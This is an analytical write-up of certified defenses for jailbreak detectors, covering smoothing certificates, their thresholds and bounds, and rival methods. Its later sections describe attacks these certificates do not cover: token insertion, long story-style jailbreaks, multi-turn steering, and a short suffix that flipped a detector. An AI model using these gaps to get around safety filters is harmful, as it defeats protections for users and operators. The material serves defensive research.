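The researchers made a million noisy copies of each of the 50 AdvBench requests from their attack tests, with β set to 0.1. A diffusion language model, which learns to restore corrupted text, reconstructed the copies, and a detector then labeled each one safe or unsafe. The detectors are ordinary language models prompted to answer "safe" whenever a request is unclear. The researchers rejected a ready-made detector from the Llama 3 family because it raised more false alarms. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight Nvidia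 H800 data-center chips.

The 99% confidence level applies to each request separately. Across 50 requests, the chance that at least one lower limit on p_A is too high could be about 40% (1 − 0.99^50). A limit that is slightly too high may still give the correct radius, because the radius is a whole number.

| Detector | Uniform (tokens) | Masking (tokens) | SmoothLLM (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
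| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

SmoothLLM's figures are higher only because they count characters. An attacker who replaces the word "explosive" may change nine characters, far more than any of these averages.

With GPT-4o, the uniform kernel leads masking by a total of one token across all 50 requests. With both Llama models, masking has the larger average. This doesn't contradict the theorem favoring uniform noise, because the theorem compares the kernels at equal p_A, and here their p_A values differ.

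### One harmful verdict in 22,000

Chen and colleagues set the detection threshold, τ, using harmless prompts from MT-Bench. They ran the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. If it labels none of them harmful, the true rate of harmful verdicts for that prompt is, with 99% confidence, no higher than

1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵

Chen, Wei and coauthors used this value as the threshold τ for every certificate. In 2025 they described the result as a false-positive rate of 0, but in the revision they no longer treat it as a measured rate. The calculation limits how often the detector misjudges noisy copies of one prompt. It doesn't measure what share of users' harmless messages the smoothed detector would flag. A harmless question about the history of explosives would trigger a false alarm if the detector misjudged just one noisy copy in 10,000. They also chose and checked the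 threshold on the same prompts, so there was no independent test.

Such a low threshold is also expensive to apply. Suppose an attack has pushed the rate of harmful verdicts down to exactly τ. The number of copies, n, that an operator needs for a 99% chance of seeing at least one harmful verdict is

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − τ) ≈ 4.605 ÷ 0.000046 ≈ 100,000

One model reconstructs each copy and the other classifies it, so checking one message could take 100,000 runs of each. Catching weaker attacks takes fewer copies. If p_A is 0.95 and the attacker changes one token, the masking certificate guarantees a rate of at least 5%, and 90 copies are enough.

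Raising the threshold would cut this cost, but it also shrinks the certificates. These are the average radii over Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o:

| Detection threshold (τ) | Masking | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The averages fall to zero at 0.1 because certifying even one substitution would then require a detector that never misses a copy, and sampling can't prove that a detector never misses one.

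The masking column also shows how the radii are distributed. The largest certifiable radius is 4 in the top row and drops by one per row to zero at 0.1, so the difference between neighboring averages is roughly the share of certificates that reach the higher radius. About 89% reach one, 26% reach two, and nearly all of those reach four. Roughly one certificate in ten therefore has a radius of zero, more than six in ten have a radius of one, and a quarter have a radius of four. Since hardly any stop at two or three, GPT-4o's average of two must also come mainly from ones and fours.

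A million copies were more than necessary. When the researchers recalculated the confidence limits as if they had drawn only 100,000, the average radii stayed the same. With 10,000, the averages fell to 1.39 for masking and 1.37 for uniform noise.

### The suffix claim

Chen and colleagues reported much larger average radii for attacks that add text to the end of a request. With Llama-3-8B as the detector and β at 0.25, the average radius is 6.57 tokens for masking, 6.41 tokens for uniform noise, and 5.26 characters for SmoothLLM.

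The January 2025 abstract described the uniform result as protection against "any possible attack" with an average suffix length of 6.41. The revision makes a narrower claim. The defense appends 20 copies of a padding string to the request and applies noise to everything after the first ten tokens. The noise has to cover the rest of the request because the defender doesn't know where an attacker's suffix begins. The radius is the number of tokens an attacker can replace within this noisy region, not the length of a suffix the attacker may append.

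A guarantee about suffix length would have to hold for every length up to the stated limit. The researchers describe a defense that always deletes the last two tokens of a prompt. It removes any two-token suffix, but it may fail against a one-token suffix because it also deletes part of the request. The 2025 claim also seems inconsistent with the fact that the five-word suffix "do not answer this question" reversed a detector's verdict.

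The large radii come mostly from the setup. AdvBench requests are short, so the ten protected tokens often contain much of the harmful request, and the detector can recognize it no matter how noisy the rest is. At β = 0.25, the highest radius that a million copies can certify is 7, and the average of 6.57 is close to that limit. Raising β to 0.5 raises the masking average to 12.35. If β is 1, the noise destroys everything after the tenth token, so the verdict depends only on the first ten tokens and the radius can be infinite.

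When the noise covers the whole request, raising β shrinks the radius instead. The masking radius for Llama-3-8B falls from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 0.94 at β = 0.5, because the noise destroys more of the words the detector needs.

### How large could a certificate be?

Some of the radii are small because changing a single word can change what a request means. If an attacker replaces "bomb" with "cake" in a request for instructions, the request becomes harmless and a good detector should let it through.

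Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed to eliminate a request's harmful meaning. A judge who always understands the meaning can guarantee a "harmful" verdict under at most K − 1 arbitrary token changes, a limit the researchers call the Human Bound. If a request is harmful only when it contains both a harmful action and a target, K is 2 and the bound is 1.

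The Human Bound averages 2.12 tokens across the 50 requests, close to GPT-4o's certified average of 2.02. But the researchers chose the key tokens themselves and made only one estimate per request, so nobody knows how closely other annotators would agree with them.

Their other upper limit, the Bayesian Bound, accounts for the noise that the defense adds. With probability β^K, the random noise hits all K key tokens and leaves nothing harmful for the detector to recognize, so p_A can't exceed 1 − β^K. Putting that maximum into the uniform certificate gives the largest possible radius for that request and those settings. For K = 2 and β = 0.1, p_A is at most 0.99, which is just too low to certify two substitutions.

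On the original requests, the average Bayesian Bound is 2.10, almost the same as the Human Bound. To see what happens with longer prompts, the researchers repeated each request several times and certified Llama-3-8B with uniform noise at β = 0.25:

| Copies of the request | Certified radius | Bayesian Bound | Human Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
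| 5 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

An attacker now has to remove the harmful meaning from every copy, so the Human Bound rises quickly. The certified radius stays fairly close to the Bayesian Bound, while the gap between the two bounds widens. The researchers conclude that most of the growing shortfall from the Human Bound comes from the smoothing itself, not the knapsack calculation.

Chen, Wei and coauthors explain that noise is more likely to remove key information from longer requests, but their formula suggests a different cause. With five copies, K averages about 16, and noise has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting every key token. The stricter limit is how rarely the original and attacked prompts produce the same noisy text. When the prompts differ in eight tokens, noise replaces all eight only about 1.5 times in 100,000, which is already below the threshold.

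Repetition also makes the method look better. An ordinary long message may name its harmful target only once, so K stays small however much text surrounds it. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't show that the certificates carry over to natural long prompts.

### When a certificate exceeds the Human Bound

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with GPT-4o for the reconstruction step and kept Llama-3-8B as the detector. With masking, the average radius rose to 2.76, above the Human Bound of 2.12.

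This is possible because the Human Bound limits a perfect judge of meaning, whereas the certificate covers whatever the detector flags. GPT-4o can guess a missing harmful word from its context, so the detector may label a text harmful even after an attacker has removed the words that made it so.

The larger number therefore also has a drawback. If the annotations are right, at least one request has a certified radius of K or more. Some harmless text must lie within that radius of the request, and the certificate guarantees that the detector flags it.

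The radius depends heavily on the reconstruction model. Vicuna and Llama-3-8B gave a radius of zero because they couldn't follow the instructions. Vicuna often repeated its system prompt, and Llama-3-8B sometimes wrote "(no output)". GPT-4o gave a radius of only 1.42 with uniform noise because it often changed harmful words into harmless ones.

### Attacks outside the certificates

The certificates cover only substitutions. If an attacker inserts one word at the start of a prompt, every later token shifts by one position, so nearly the whole prompt may count as changed in a position-by-position comparison. Deleting a word causes the same problem. To cover such edits, Chen and colleagues would need a noise rule that also inserts and deletes tokens at random, and a new calculation for that rule.

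The guarantee also does not cover long jailbreaks in natural language. An attacker may surround a request with a story or sample conversations, adding hundreds of tokens. The harmful demonstrations that made Vicuna-7B easier to jailbreak under noise are an example.

The certificates also don't cover the chat model's output. A detector can be certified on a known request and still miss a different harmful request, which the chat model may then answer. Nor can an operator look up the radius for a new message, because the radius belongs to the original request and the operator sees only the altered one.

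### What other certificates assume

Some rival methods cover attacks that these certificates leave out. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which removes tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. When an attacker has appended up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the attack fails whenever the filter flags that request.

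This takes only 21 checks for a 20-token suffix, and it gives the guarantee about suffix length that the 2025 abstract had claimed. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, far more checks are needed, because there are about 138 billion ways to delete 20 tokens from a 40-token prompt. Kumar and colleagues name running time as the main limitation. Longer deletions also cause more false alarms, because each extra version gives the filter another chance to misjudge a safe prompt. Deleting tokens also doesn't restore words that the attacker has replaced in the request itself.

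Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that small character changes tend to break jailbreaks, and the guarantee in their paper *SmoothLLM* assumes they always do. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces this assumption with a chance of success estimated from known attacks, but an attacker could still invent a jailbreak that works after more character changes.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs the altered prompt before the chat model answers, much as DiffTextPure does. Their defense takes a majority vote over N altered copies. To make the vote refuse with probability at least 1 − ε, they require each copy to produce a refusal with probability

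α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N)

For 95% reliability, α must be about 0.89 with ten copies or 0.62 with a hundred. The formula is sound, but an attacker will look for prompts that make α small. Lin and colleagues address this by assuming that α rises at least in proportion to the amount of disruption. They call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant normally limits how fast a function can change and doesn't guarantee that it rises.

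*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses synonyms as noise to preserve meaning. It reduces a text to its most important words, makes copies with some of those words replaced, discards copies whose meaning has drifted, and takes a majority vote. With ChatGPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for judging sentiment, 3.51 for sorting news articles and 1.16 for math problems. None of these certificates concerns jailbreaks.

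Their bound also contains a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that measures how reliably the synonyms preserve meaning. Suppose a text has 20 words, the noise leaves five unchanged, and 95% of the noisy copies get the right one of two possible labels. The certified radius is 2 if γ is 1, but 6 if γ is 0.5. A certificate that uses the lower value is valid only if that value holds for every permitted attack, including ones designed to make the synonyms misleading. The radius applies to the shortened text, so it doesn't directly cover edits to the full text that change which words the method keeps.

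All of these methods certify a single input, but many jailbreaks take place over several turns of conversation. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, cite the knapsack certificate as an existing single-turn method. They compare variants of their own approach instead of using the certificate as a baseline, because no earlier method certifies whole conversations.

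Chen, Wei and coauthors show that guarantees for single turns weaken quickly when multiplied together. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guarantee falls to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty. To get a guarantee that declines more slowly, they assume that a conversation usually keeps most of its safety margin from one turn to the next. Their experiments estimate how often this happens by sampling, but the theorem requires the assumption to hold against every permitted attacker. The guarantee also covers only small edits to each message, set at five characters in the main tests. It does not cover an attacker who steers the conversation with freely written messages.
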